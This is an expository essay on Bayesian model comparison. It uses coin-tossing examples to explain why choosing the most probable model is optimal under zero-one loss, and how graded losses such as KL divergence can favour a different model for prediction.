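# Bayes factors, zero-one loss and predictive accuracy: choosing among models that are wrong to different degrees

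## Bayes factors, loss functions and the measurement of forecasts

Bayesian model comparison uses probability to choose among rival explanations of the same data. The analyst gives each candidate model a probability, observes the data and revises the probabilities by Bayes's theorem. The Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models gave to the observed data, determines how much their relative probabilities change. Harold Jeffreys developed the method in a 1935 paper and in the book *Theory of Probability*, and Alan Turing reached it independently at about the same time. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) reviews the method's uses in genetics, sports, ecology, sociology and psychology.

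Their sports example shows the kind of question the method suits. Basketball fans believe that players have hot days and cold days. In 44 games of the 1986–87 season, Larry Bird's shooting percentage ranged from 21% to 92%, with an average of 53.5%. A conventional significance test did not reject the hypothesis that his probability of success never changed. But a test can fail to reject a hypothesis because the hypothesis is true or because 44 games are too few to show that it is false, and the analyst cannot tell which. A Bayes factor can measure how strongly the data support this simple model over one in which Bird's probability of success varies from game to game.

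A bookmaker who sets odds on Bird's next game cares little whether the probability is exactly constant, so long as the odds are good. Much of the argument over Bayes factors is about how well a method built to answer the fan's question, whether the probability is constant, also helps the bookmaker set good odds.

### Two models of a coin

Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, write a statistical model as a function $f(y;\theta)$ that gives a probability distribution over possible data $y$ for each value of a parameter $\theta$. A Bayesian adds a prior distribution $\pi(\theta)$, which spreads probability over the values of $\theta$ before any data come in. The prior counts as part of the model, so the same formula with a different prior is a different model and may have quite a different Bayes factor.

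Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. Under model F, the coin is fair, so its probability of heads, $\theta$, is 0.5 and there is nothing to estimate. Under model U, $\theta$ is fixed but unknown, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1.

Under F the calculation is short. Seven heads and three tails can fall in 120 different orders, each with probability 1/1024, which makes 0.117 in all. Under U the answer depends on $\theta$. A coin with $\theta = 0.7$ would give 7 heads with probability 0.267, while one with $\theta = 0.2$ would do so less than once in a thousand tries. The marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, averages these probabilities over the prior:

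$$p(D\mid M)=\int p(D\mid\theta,M)\,\pi(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta .$$

For U the integral comes to 1/11, or 0.091. (With a uniform prior, all eleven possible counts of heads from 0 to 10 are equally probable in advance.)

So F gave the data a higher probability than U did, even though U contains a value of $\theta$ that fits more than twice as well as a fair coin. This is because U's marginal likelihood also averages over the values that fit badly. Rougier and Priebe give an exact expression for this penalty. The log marginal likelihood equals the log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameter value minus a term they call flexibility, which is the log of the ratio of posterior to prior density at that value. Here the data raise the density at $\theta = 0.7$ by a factor of 2.94, so U's marginal likelihood is 0.267 divided by 2.94, or 0.091. For a given best fit, the more the density at that value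 rises from prior to posterior, the lower the marginal likelihood.

The Bayes factor for F against U is 0.117/0.091, or 1.29. To turn it into a probability one needs odds, meaning the probability of one model divided by the probability of the other. Bayes's theorem then takes the form

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{Bayes factor}\times\text{prior odds}.$$

Someone who started at even odds ends at 1.29 to 1 for F, a posterior model probability of 56%. Someone who took the coin from ordinary change and started at 9 to 1 for F ends at 11.6 to 1, or 92%. The Bayes factor is the same for both people, which is a good reason to report it by itself and let readers supply their own prior odds.

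Kass and Raftery give verbal labels to ranges of Bayes factors. Their scale modifies one by Jeffreys, mainly by raising the threshold for strong evidence from 10 to 20.

| Bayes factor for one model over another | Twice its natural logarithm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | Not worth more than a bare mention |
| 3 to 20 | 2 to 6 | Positive |
| 20 to 150 | 6 to 10 | Strong |
| Over 150 | Over 10 | Very strong |

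The coin's Bayes factor of 1.29 is in the bottom category. Ten tosses could not have given strong evidence for F, since even 5 heads gives a Bayes factor of only 2.7 in its favour. They could have given much stronger evidence against it, since 9 heads gives 9.3 in favour of U and 10 heads gives 93. The labels roughly describe common standards, which can change with context. Kass and Raftery cite an argument that, for forensic evidence alone to be conclusive in a criminal trial, it should bring the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1.

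The prior on $\theta$ also affects the Bayes factor, and more data do not remove this effect as quickly as one might hope. Suppose we know that anyone who tampers with a coin weights it towards heads, and so spread U's prior evenly over 0.5 to 1. The marginal likelihood of U rises to 0.161, and the same 7 heads now yield a Bayes factor of 1.38 against the fair coin. Kass and Raftery see this dependence as an advantage, because a prior can bring in outside information, but also as a drawback, because the prior may be hard to set when there is none.

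### Decisions and losses

A posterior probability of 56% does not tell anyone what to do. For that one needs a decision problem, which Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, set out as four components: the available actions, the possible states of the world, a function that attaches a value to each action in each state, and current beliefs about the states. If the function records rewards it is a utility, and if it records costs it is a loss. The two are interchangeable up to a change of sign. The best action is the one with the smallest expected loss, where

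$$\text{expected loss of } a=\sum_{s}L(a,s)\,p(s\mid D).$$

Suppose a casino inspector with even prior odds on our coin can either pass it or withdraw it. Withdrawing a fair coin costs 1 unit, the price of a replacement, and passing an unfair one costs 10. The expected loss is then 0.44 × 10, about 4.4, for passing the coin and 0.56 × 1, about 0.6, for withdrawing it, so the inspector should withdraw the coin even though it is probably fair.

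The action can also be the choice of a model. Rougier and Priebe write $L(i,j)$ for the loss from choosing model $i$ when model $j$ is true. The simplest version is the zero-one loss, which is 0 if $i=j$ and 1 otherwise. They note that it "treats all wrong choices as equally-wrong" and regard it as a pragmatic default when there is no obvious loss to use. Under this loss, the best decision is to choose the most probable model. The inspector's losses of 1 and 10 are an example of a generalized zero-one loss, which may depend on the kind of error. Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, state that testing with Bayes factors is optimal under losses of this type. They say the two losses should be fixed before the data arrive, because these losses determine the threshold for the Bayes factor. In practice, they say, people usually pick the threshold afterwards and without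 reference to any loss.

The inspector's costs are unrealistic. Passing a coin that lands heads 51% of the time costs 10, and so does passing one that lands heads 90% of the time, because both count as unfair. A real casino would lose more on the second coin. A graded loss fixes this because it grows with the distance between the chosen model and the truth. Vehtari and Ojanen similarly point out that model selection under zero-one utility ignores how well the candidates predict. Using a graded loss requires a definition of distance between probability distributions, and the usual one starts from the scoring of forecasts.

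### Scoring a forecast

The log score of a forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. In an example from MacKay (2025), *Who has the best probabilities?*, Brazil wins a football match. A forecaster who gave Brazil a 55% chance scores −0.60, one who gave it 50% scores −0.69, and one who gave each of the three possible results a third scores −1.10. A forecaster who ruled out a Brazilian win scores minus infinity. MacKay grants that some people see this as a defect, but compares the forecaster to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game.

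The log score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the many other scores with this property. (It puts a minus sign in front of the log score, so that lower is better; both conventions are common.) The best known alternative is the Brier score, which uses squared differences between forecast and outcome. All proper scores rank the true distribution first in the long run, but Waghmare and Ziegel stress that they can rank two imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. In MacKay's football match, the forecast of 50% win, 30% draw and 20% loss beats the forecast of 55%, 45% and 0% on the Brier score but loses to it on the log score. So when every candidate model is wrong, which one forecasts best can depend on the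 score. The log score is the most common choice in model selection, partly because it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

One match says little about a forecaster. What we would like to know is the expected log score, the average that a model would get on new data. Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, define it, under the usual name of expected log predictive density or elpd, as

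$$\mathrm{elpd}(M)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y}\left[\log p(\tilde y\mid D,M)\right],$$

where $\tilde y$ is a new observation and the average runs over the process that really generates the data. The forecast $p(\tilde y\mid D,M)$ is the model's own prediction after it has learned from $D$. For F this is always 50% heads. For U it is the average of $\theta$ over its posterior distribution, which after 7 heads in 10 tosses is two thirds.

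The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log score lost by forecasting with a distribution $q$ when $p$ is true:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the coin really lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster who uses F loses on average 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5), or 0.082 nats per toss. MacKay interprets the divergence through betting. If someone offers even odds on this coin to a bettor who knows the bias, the bettor's best long-run policy is to stake 40% of the bank on heads each time. The average growth in the logarithm of the bank is then exactly the KL divergence, and here the bank grows by about 8.6% per toss.

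The order of the two distributions matters, because a 70% forecast for a fair coin loses 0.087 nats, while a 50% forecast for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time loses 0.082. KL divergence is therefore not a true distance, but it works well enough as a graded loss. It is zero only when the forecast is exactly right, and it is very small for small errors. If the coin's true probability of heads is 0.51, F is strictly false but loses only 0.0002 nats per toss. U, whose parameter can take the value 0.51, loses 0.052 because our ten tosses have left it with a poor estimate.

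### When no candidate is true

The 56% figure for the fair coin holds only if one of the two models is true, a situation Bayesians call M-closed. Vehtari and Ojanen remark that, taken literally, this situation seldom occurs outside cases such as a computer simulation in which one of the candidates generated the data. Our coin could easily fall outside it, because both F and U assume that each toss has the same chance of heads regardless of earlier tosses, and someone skilled at flipping coins might break that assumption.

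In the M-open situation, none of the candidates is true and nobody can write the truth down as a model. The posterior probabilities still add up to 1, but it is no longer clear what they are probabilities of. Definitions of M-open vary. Vehtari and Ojanen place a third case, M-completed, between M-closed and M-open, for an analyst who has no exhaustive list of candidates but has one rich model that adequately expresses their beliefs about future data. Clarke and Yao reserve M-open for data with no stable generating process. Their example is the complete works of Shakespeare treated as a string of letters, from which no analysis would produce a 155th sonnet. Most applied data have some generating process, but it is too complicated to specify.

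Riha and colleagues define a model's KL-closest parameter value as the one whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Even a false model may have such a value, so one can rank several wrong models by how close each comes to the truth.

Nor does anyone have to pick a single model in order to make a forecast. Bayesian model averaging uses all of them, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

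$$p(\tilde y\mid D)=\sum_{k}p(\tilde y\mid D,M_k)\,p(M_k\mid D).$$

For the coin at even prior odds, this gives 0.56 × 0.50 + 0.44 × 0.67, a 57% chance of heads on the next toss. The weights depend on the M-closed assumption. Stacking was designed to avoid this assumption, and chooses weights by how well the combined model forecasts held-out data.

The most probable model is often, but not always, the one that forecasts best. A posterior model probability is the probability that a candidate is true, assuming that one of the candidates is. Choosing the model with the highest posterior probability implies a zero-one loss, which treats every wrong model as an equally bad choice, however close it is to the truth. The expected log score instead measures how well each candidate would predict unseen data, so a model close to the truth scores almost as well as the true one. Rougier and Priebe, who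 favour the marginal likelihood as a default, see no reason in advance why one method should give the best choice for both inference about a system and prediction. *Optimal predictive model selection* goes further and argues that the model with the highest posterior probability is often not the optimal Bayesian choice for prediction. If that is right, an analyst who picks a model by its Bayes factor and then uses it to forecast has adopted a loss function that the forecasting task may not justify.

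## Why choosing the most probable model is optimal under zero-one loss

Suppose an analyst has K candidate models, exactly one of them true, and must pick one. Vehtari and Ojanen score the choice with a zero-one utility, which is 1 for picking the true model and 0 for picking any other. The analyst does not know which model is true, so the expected utility of picking $M_k$ is an average over all the possibilities, with the posterior probabilities as weights:

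$$\bar u(M_k)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}u(M_k,M_j)\,p(M_j\mid D)=p(M_k\mid D).$$

Every term in the sum is zero except the one in which $M_k$ is true, and that term is $1\times p(M_k\mid D)$. The expected utility of choosing a model is therefore the probability that it is true, and the expected loss is one minus that probability, so the best choice is the most probable model. Among thirty candidates, the most probable model might have a posterior probability of only 10%, but every other choice would be at least as likely to be wrong.

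The argument also applies to parameter estimation. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) uses the same utility for a discrete parameter, and the best estimate is again the value with the highest posterior probability.

A model's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. If we also assume that all the priors are equal, the most probable model is the one with the highest marginal likelihood, which has a Bayes factor above 1 against each of its rivals. If the priors are not equal, the most probable model can differ from the one the Bayes factor favours, as Cressie (2022) points out in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*. Suppose that our coin lands heads in 9 of 10 tosses, which gives a Bayes factor of 9.3 in favour of U. Someone who began with odds of 20 to 1 for F still ends with odds of 2.1 to 1 for F, a probability of 68%.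 If they chose U because of its Bayes factor, they would be choosing a model they think is probably false.

### Unequal penalties

Zero-one loss also treats both kinds of mistake alike, and few practical problems do. Let H be a hypothesis and Hᶜ its only rival. Write $L_{12}$ for the loss from accepting H when Hᶜ is true, and $L_{21}$ for the loss from accepting Hᶜ when H is true. Correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting H then has an expected loss of $L_{12}\,P(H^c\mid D)$, and accepting Hᶜ has an expected loss of $L_{21}\,P(H\mid D)$. Accepting H is at least as good when

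$$\frac{P(H\mid D)}{P(H^c\mid D)}\ \ge\ \frac{L_{12}}{L_{21}}.$$

The left side is the posterior odds, which equal the Bayes factor $B$ times the prior odds $O(H)$. Dividing by the prior odds gives

$$B\ \ge\ \frac{L_{12}}{L_{21}\,O(H)}.$$

Kadane and Dickey (1980) state the rule in this form in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Simplification of Models*. With equal losses and even prior odds, the threshold is 1, so the rule is to choose the model with the higher marginal likelihood.

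The casino inspector, who loses 10 units by passing an unfair coin and 1 by withdrawing a fair one, needs a Bayes factor of 10 for F at even prior odds. No result from ten tosses gives a Bayes factor that high, so the inspector should withdraw the coin whatever the result and has no reason to toss it. If the coin came from ordinary change and the prior odds are 9 to 1 for F, the threshold falls to 1.11. Seven heads give a Bayes factor of 1.29, so the inspector should pass the coin. The posterior odds are then 11.6 to 1, so the inspector does not need to know the losses exactly, only that the loss from passing an unfair coin is less than 11.6 times the loss from withdrawing a fair one.

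Giving correct decisions a nonzero loss changes little, because only the difference in loss between the wrong and the right decision matters. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the cognitive sciences in which a true discovery has a utility of 1, a false discovery −1.5, correctly declining to claim a discovery 0.5, and missing a real one −0.5. A false claim is therefore 2 units worse than the right decision, and a missed discovery is 1.5 units worse. At even prior odds, a researcher with these utilities should claim a discovery whenever the Bayes factor for it is above 2/1.5, or about 1.33.

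That is far below 10, which Schad and colleagues describe as a common threshold for declaring a discovery. At even prior odds, a threshold of 10 is right for someone who thinks a false claim is ten times as bad as a missed one. Schad and colleagues say that their own values are arbitrary, and they describe both the threshold of 10 and picking the most probable model as heuristics. That description seems fair when no loss has been stated, but picking the most probable model is exactly right for someone with a zero-one loss.

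The threshold formula also shows that prior odds and losses affect the choice only in combination. Someone who holds prior odds of 9 to 1 for F, but picks whichever model has the higher marginal likelihood, is acting as if wrongly accepting F were nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. This bears on a complaint in Robert (2022), *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses*. A loss function justifies using posterior probabilities, but they depend on prior weights that are hard to specify. Bayes factors avoid the weights but lose that direct justification, unless one builds the weights into the loss. Robert (2015), in *The expected demise of the Bayes factor*, observes that Jeffreys's *Theory of Probability* has no section on making decisions with Bayes factors, only a qualitative scale for the strength of evidence in an appendix.

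There can be more than two possible actions. *Familial inference* (2022) adds a third, declaring the result indeterminate, which has a loss of 1 whichever hypothesis is true, compared with 20 for accepting the wrong one. Accepting a hypothesis is then worthwhile only if its probability of being wrong is below 1 in 20, so its posterior probability must be above 95%. With even prior odds, this requires a Bayes factor above 19, close to Kass and Raftery's threshold of 20 for strong evidence. For our coin, the probability of F is 56%, far below 95%, so the result is indeterminate.

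### When the Bayes factor is enough

In all these examples, the loss depends only on which hypothesis is true. Kadane and Dickey asked what happens when it also depends on the value of the parameter, as the casino's losses surely do.

Let $V(\theta)$ be the advantage of accepting H over rejecting it when the true parameter value is $\theta$. It is positive where accepting H is the better decision and negative where rejecting it is. Write $\bar V_H$ for the average of $V$ over the analyst's current beliefs about $\theta$ on the assumption that H is true, and $\bar V_{H^c}$ for the average on the assumption that it is false. The expected advantage of accepting H is

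$$\bar V_H\,P(H\mid D)+\bar V_{H^c}\,P(H^c\mid D).$$

If $\bar V_H$ is positive, accepting H is at least as good as rejecting it when

$$\frac{P(H\mid D)}{P(H^c\mid D)}\ \ge\ -\frac{\bar V_{H^c}}{\bar V_H}.$$

The right side depends on the two averages, which change as data update the analyst's beliefs about $\theta$ within each hypothesis. If the right side were fixed, this would be the earlier threshold. The Bayes factor is a sufficient summary of the data only if the averages do not change.

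Kadane and Dickey's theorem gives the condition for this. If $V$ is bounded and continuous, its average is the same under every probability density for $\theta$ on H if and only if $V$ is constant throughout H. The same holds for Hᶜ.

If $V$ is constant, its average is the same for all densities. For the converse, suppose that $V$ is higher at some value $\theta_1$ than at another value $\theta_2$. Since $V$ is continuous, it is higher everywhere in a small region around $\theta_1$ than anywhere in a small region around $\theta_2$. A density that lies entirely in the first region then gives a higher average than one that lies entirely in the second, so the average is not the same for all densities. Real posterior distributions may never exclude the rest of the parameter space completely, but Kadane and Dickey argue that the proof needs only distributions that put as much of their probability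 as we like near any given value. They add that the posteriors from all possible data sets typically include these.

The best decision can therefore differ between two data sets that have the same Bayes factor. Suppose players at the casino always bet one unit on heads at even money, the coin will stay in use for 100 tosses, and a replacement costs 1 unit. A coin with probability of heads $\theta$ loses the casino $100(2\theta-1)$ units on average, which is a gain if $\theta$ is below 0.5. Under model U, the average of $\theta$ is two thirds after 7 heads in 10 and one third after 3 heads in 10. In both cases the Bayes factor for F is 1.29, so F has a probability of 56% at even prior odds. But averaged over both models, passing the coin costs the casino 14.6 units after 7 heads and earns it 14.6 units after 3. A casino that cares only about money will withdraw the first coin and keep the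 second.

The same thing can happen with a symmetric loss. Suppose gamblers can bet on either side and will exploit any bias, so that passing a coin costs $520(\theta-0.5)^2$ units. With this constant, the average cost under U after 5 heads in 10 is 10 units, the figure we gave the inspector. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time now costs 0.05 units, and one that lands heads 90% of the time costs 83. A replacement still costs 1. After 5 heads, the inspector should pass the coin only if the posterior odds for F are at least 9 to 1. After 7 heads, the average cost under U rises to 23 units and the odds should be at least 22 to 1, so no single threshold fixed in advance is right for both results.

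Kadane and Dickey think that when a hypothesis H is wrongly accepted, it nearly always matters "whether, although wrong, H is close to correct or very far from correct". Their example is a test of whether the mean of a normal distribution is exactly 10. Accepting 10 when the mean is 10.01 is hardly a mistake, but accepting it when the mean is 40 may be a disaster. A Bayes factor measures only how far the data favour 10 over the alternative as a whole. Kadane and Dickey reach this conclusion even if the analyst believes that the mean may be exactly 10, although they doubt that anyone in econometrics should believe this.

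### Working backward from the loss

Perhaps we started with the wrong hypothesis. We could instead start with a sensible utility and define H as the set of parameter values for which accepting H is the better decision. For the casino, passing the coin costs less than replacing it if $\theta$ is between 0.456 and 0.544, so H becomes the hypothesis that the coin is close enough to fair to be worth keeping. This is a more sensible hypothesis to test, but its Bayes factor is still not sufficient for the decision, because the cost of a mistake varies with $\theta$ outside the interval.

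Kadane and Dickey tried this for a different problem, the one a modeller usually faces, and the result was poor. Suppose the modeller can either simplify by declaring that the mean is 10 or estimate the mean from the data, and the penalty is squared error. The best estimate is then the posterior mean, say 10.4. Declaring 10 is better than estimating 10.4 if the true mean is closer to 10, so H is the set of all values below 10.2. That set includes 10, but also 3 and −50. H also depends on the data, since a posterior mean of 9.6 would have made it the set of all values above 9.8.

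So the hypothesis that the mean is 10 has become a half-line, and its direction depends on the data that are supposed to test it. Adding a reward for simplicity moves the boundary but still leaves a half-line. The two authors write that their attempts to link decision theory with the choice of a probability model have failed, and that either the Bayesian approach or classical hypothesis testing must be abandoned. They keep the Bayesian approach and spend the rest of the chapter choosing regression models by how well the models predict.

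The casino has two fixed actions, neither of which depends on an estimate, so its version of H stays fixed. Most modellers who reject a simple model have to replace it with an estimate, whose quality depends on the data. I therefore expect the backward method to work for some practical decisions but to fail for choosing a model to estimate or forecast with.

### What "optimal only under zero-one loss" means

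The most probable model can also be a good choice under other losses. If one model has a posterior probability of 99.9%, almost any reasonable loss will lead to the same choice. Under a generalized zero-one loss, though, the analyst can fix a threshold before seeing the data, compare the posterior odds with it afterwards, and be sure of making the best decision whatever the data were.

With two fully specified models, the guarantee holds for every loss. Each hypothesis contains a single parameter value, so $V$ cannot vary within it and the theorem's condition holds. Suppose the only candidates are a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, and the loss is the KL divergence, which takes distance into account. Forecasting with the fair coin when the other is true loses 0.64 nats per toss, and forecasting 99% heads for a fair coin loses 1.61. The ratio of the first loss to the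 second is 0.39, so choosing the fair coin is better whenever the posterior odds for it are at least 0.39 to 1, a probability of 28%. The less probable model can therefore be the better choice, but the Bayes factor is still all the analyst needs from the data.

If the second coin lands heads 70% of the time, the two losses are 0.082 and 0.087 and the threshold is 0.94. As the models get closer together, the two losses shrink at about the same rate and their ratio approaches 1. Between two similar, fully specified models, a graded loss therefore leads to nearly the same rule as zero-one loss, and the graded loss from choosing the wrong model is very small.

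A third model breaks the guarantee. Call the candidates A, B and C, with posterior probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, and let $L(A,C)$ be the loss from choosing A when C is true. Choosing A is better than choosing B if

$$L(A,B)\,p_B+L(A,C)\,p_C\ <\ L(B,A)\,p_A+L(B,C)\,p_C .$$

Let $L(A,C)$ be the loss from choosing A when C is true. Under zero-one loss, $L(A,C)$ and $L(B,C)$ are both 1, so the $p_C$ terms cancel when we compare the expected losses of A and B, and A is the better choice if it is more probable than B. Under a graded loss, these terms need not cancel. If C closely resembles B but not A, then $L(B,C)$ is small, and the possibility that C is true becomes a reason to choose B. The Bayes factor between A and B contains no information about C's probability or its resemblance to either model.

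Free parameters have a similar effect even when there are only two models, because a model with a free parameter is in effect a collection of fully specified models. Most comparisons in practice are of this kind, including F against U.

### Evidence without a decision

Many defenders of Bayes factors would say that none of this applies to them, because they are not trying to decide anything. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2015), in *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence*, define the evidence in data as the change the data make to our beliefs about hypotheses. The Bayes factor is that change, because Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior odds by the Bayes factor to give the posterior odds.

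Morey and colleagues illustrate this with buttered toast. Of 50 slices that fall to the floor, 30 land butter side down. The Bayes factor for the hypothesis that toast tends to land butter side down is 1.59 relative to the hypothesis that it has no tendency either way, and 9.8 relative to the hypothesis that it tends to land butter side up. These Bayes factors measure how far we should revise our opinions about toast, and nobody has to act on them. They hold that how one uses the evidence is separate from how one weighs it.

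Scientists who publish a result don't know their readers' prior odds or losses, which is a good reason to report a Bayes factor. Readers can then supply their own, provided that they accept the same models and the same priors on the parameters. Schad and colleagues likewise suggest that researchers who cannot construct useful utilities should probably report their inferences and leave the decision to others.

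But in their reply, Morey and colleagues give up model selection, accepting that selecting a model implies that it is in some way good enough and that a Bayes factor alone cannot show this. The model with the highest Bayes factor may fit badly, and one that nobody has thought of yet may do much better. Morey and colleagues also consider it misguided to think of scientific models as true or false, so they cannot easily defend model selection with zero-one loss, which rewards choosing the true model. By Kadane and Dickey's theorem, readers with a graded loss need the posterior distribution of the parameters within each model, as well as the published Bayes factor, to work out their own decision.

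It is also unclear how many users of Bayes factors only measure evidence, without making a decision. In a 2025 blog post, *My BJPS paper*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo says that Bayes factors are typically used as tests, with thresholds for calling the evidence for a hypothesis weak or strong. Mayo is a critic of Bayesian testing, but her remark fits the common practice of claiming a discovery when the Bayes factor reaches 10. Claiming a discovery is a decision, and justifying the threshold requires a loss.

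### Admissibility

Rougier and Priebe defend choosing a model by its marginal likelihood, and they accept that this is a decision. Part of their argument is meant for Bayesians who would rather not think hard about prior probabilities. If the models' prior probabilities are roughly equal, or differ much less than their marginal likelihoods, the model with the highest marginal likelihood will usually also be the most probable.

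The other part is for statisticians who reject prior probabilities for models. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule has an expected loss at least as low whichever model is true and lower for at least one model. Choosing the model with the highest marginal likelihood is admissible under zero-one loss. With equal priors, this rule has the lowest average loss over the models, and a rule that did at least as well under every model and better under one would have a lower average, which is impossible. The proof uses equal priors only as a mathematical device, so nobody has to believe in them.

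For ten tosses of the coin, choosing the model with the higher marginal likelihood means choosing F after 3 to 7 heads and U otherwise. The table compares this rule with three others. Under zero-one loss, the expected loss is the probability of choosing the wrong model.

| Choose F when the number of heads is | Error if F is true | Error if U is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 34% | 27% | 31% |
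| 3 to 7 | 11% | 45% | 28% |
| 2 to 8 | 2% | 64% | 33% |
| Anything from 0 to 10 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The rule based on marginal likelihood necessarily has the lowest average loss, but all four rules are admissible. Even the last, which ignores the tosses, is admissible because it is the only rule that is never wrong about a fair coin. Rougier and Priebe acknowledge that admissibility is "a low bar", though an important one. They describe the argument as suggestive rather than compelling, and less persuasive for a frequentist than for a Bayesian.

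They also make the argument only for zero-one loss, which counts every wrong choice equally, however close the coin is to fair. In the table, when U is true, about 70% of the errors from choosing F after 3 to 7 heads occur with coins whose probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7.

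## Choosing by distance from the truth when one model is true

The most probable model can be a poor choice even when one of the candidates is exactly right, so there is a reason to question Bayes factors besides the frequent objection that all models are wrong. We can see this by keeping the posterior probabilities from Bayes's theorem and changing only the loss, from zero-one to the KL divergence between the true model and the chosen one.

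### Three coins

A gambler owns three coins, which land heads with probability 0.30, 0.55 and 0.60, and is using one of them. After some tosses, the posterior probabilities that each coin is the one in use are 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28. A bookmaker must use one coin's probability of heads as the forecast for all later tosses. The table shows the loss from each choice, in nats per toss, for each coin that might be in use, followed by the two expected losses.

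| Coin chosen | Loss if 0.30 is true | Loss if 0.55 is true | Loss if 0.60 is true | Expected KL loss | Expected zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.192 | 0.097 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.127 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | 0.184 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.72 |

Each coin's expected KL loss is the sum of the three losses in its row, weighted by the posterior probabilities. For the 0.55 coin it is 0.40 × 0.127 + 0.28 × 0.005, or 0.052. Under zero-one loss the best choice is the 0.30 coin, because it is the most probable. Under KL loss the 0.55 coin is the best choice, the 0.60 coin is second although it is the least probable, and the 0.30 coin is the worst.

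The 0.55 and 0.60 coins are so similar that a bookmaker who picks 0.55 when the truth is 0.60 loses only 0.005 nats per toss. The 28% probability of the 0.60 coin therefore counts almost wholly in favour of choosing 0.55. The two coins have a combined probability of 60%. If their relative odds stayed the same, the 0.30 coin would need a probability of about 55.5% to become the best choice.

Under zero-one loss, the choice depends on how finely the list divides the possibilities. Suppose the bookmaker replaces the two similar coins with one that lands heads 57.3% of the time, and gives it their combined probability of 60%. Zero-one loss now picks the new coin over the 0.30 coin, although the bookmaker's beliefs have hardly changed. KL loss favours the higher probability of heads with either list.

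### The averaged forecast as a stand-in for the truth

There is a quicker way to find the best coin. Write $p_j(y)$ for the forecast of model $M_j$ and $\bar p(y)$ for the model-averaged forecast. The expected KL loss from choosing $M_k$ is then

$$\sum_j p(M_j\mid D)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_j\,\|\,p_k)=\sum_j p(M_j\mid D)\sum_y p_j(y)\log p_j(y)\;-\;\sum_y \bar p(y)\log p_k(y).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every $M_k$. The sum in the second term is the expected log score of $M_k$ if new data came from the averaged forecast $\bar p$. So the model with the smallest expected KL loss has the highest expected log score under $\bar p$.

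For the three coins, the averaged forecast gives heads a probability of 0.464. On tosses from a coin with that probability, the 0.30, 0.55 and 0.60 coins would have expected log scores of −0.750, −0.705 and −0.728 per toss, so 0.55 is again the best choice. Squared error gives the same ranking, because 0.55 is closest to 0.464, followed by 0.60 and then 0.30.

The bookmaker would do better still by forecasting the average, 0.464, which has an expected KL loss of 0.038. Each coin's expected loss is 0.038 plus the coin's divergence from the average, which is 0.059, 0.015 and 0.038 for the three coins, apart from rounding. Vehtari and Ojanen accordingly see no need to select a model when the analyst has a rich one that has passed its checks. They note that an analyst may still want a simpler model, for example because measuring more variables in future would be costly or because a complicated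 model is hard to explain.

They also show that the result holds when the models have free parameters. Each candidate then forecasts with its own predictive distribution, and the unknown truth consists of a model and a parameter value. For the fair coin F and the unknown coin U after 7 heads in 10 tosses, F's forecast diverges from the averaged forecast by 0.011 nats and U's by 0.019. F is therefore the better single choice, and here it is also the more probable model.

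San Martini and Spezzaferri proposed this criterion in 1984. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) traces the approach back to Dennis Lindley, who in 1968 chose variables for a regression by comparing each smaller model with the model that contained all of them. Lindley measured the difference by squared error, while San Martini and Spezzaferri used KL divergence and compared each model with the model average. *A generalized predictive criterion for model selection* (Trottini and Spezzaferri, 2002) extended the criterion to the alpha-divergences, a family of measures that includes KL divergence.

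The criterion can recommend a model that is almost certainly false. Suppose that the coins land heads 30%, 50% and 70% of the time and have posterior probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Choosing the fair coin has an expected loss of 0.081 nats per toss, compared with 0.168 for either of the others. The fair coin therefore gives the best single forecast, even though there is a 98% chance that it is the wrong coin. Choosing it makes sense for a bookmaker who has to offer odds on the next toss, but not for someone who wants to know which coin the gambler is using.

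### The median probability model

With three coins, we can work out every expected loss by hand, but a regression with 30 possible explanatory variables has more than a billion submodels, and the calculation may be too slow. Barbieri and Berger, in *Optimal predictive model selection*, therefore looked for cases in which the posterior probabilities alone identify the best model for prediction. They hoped to find conditions under which the most probable model was best, but to their surprise, every optimality theorem they could prove was about a different model.

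The setting is the normal linear model, which predicts an outcome by multiplying each variable by a coefficient and adding up the results, with normally distributed errors. A submodel leaves out some variables by setting their coefficients to zero. The loss is the squared error of a future prediction. As with KL loss, the best submodel is the one whose prediction is closest to the model-averaged prediction, because the expected squared error equals a constant plus the squared distance between the two.

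With two models, this rule always picks the more probable one, since the weighted average of their predictions lies nearer to the prediction with more weight. This also holds when the models have free parameters, provided each predicts with its own posterior mean. With three models, Barbieri and Berger write, one can tell essentially nothing about which is best from the posterior probabilities alone.

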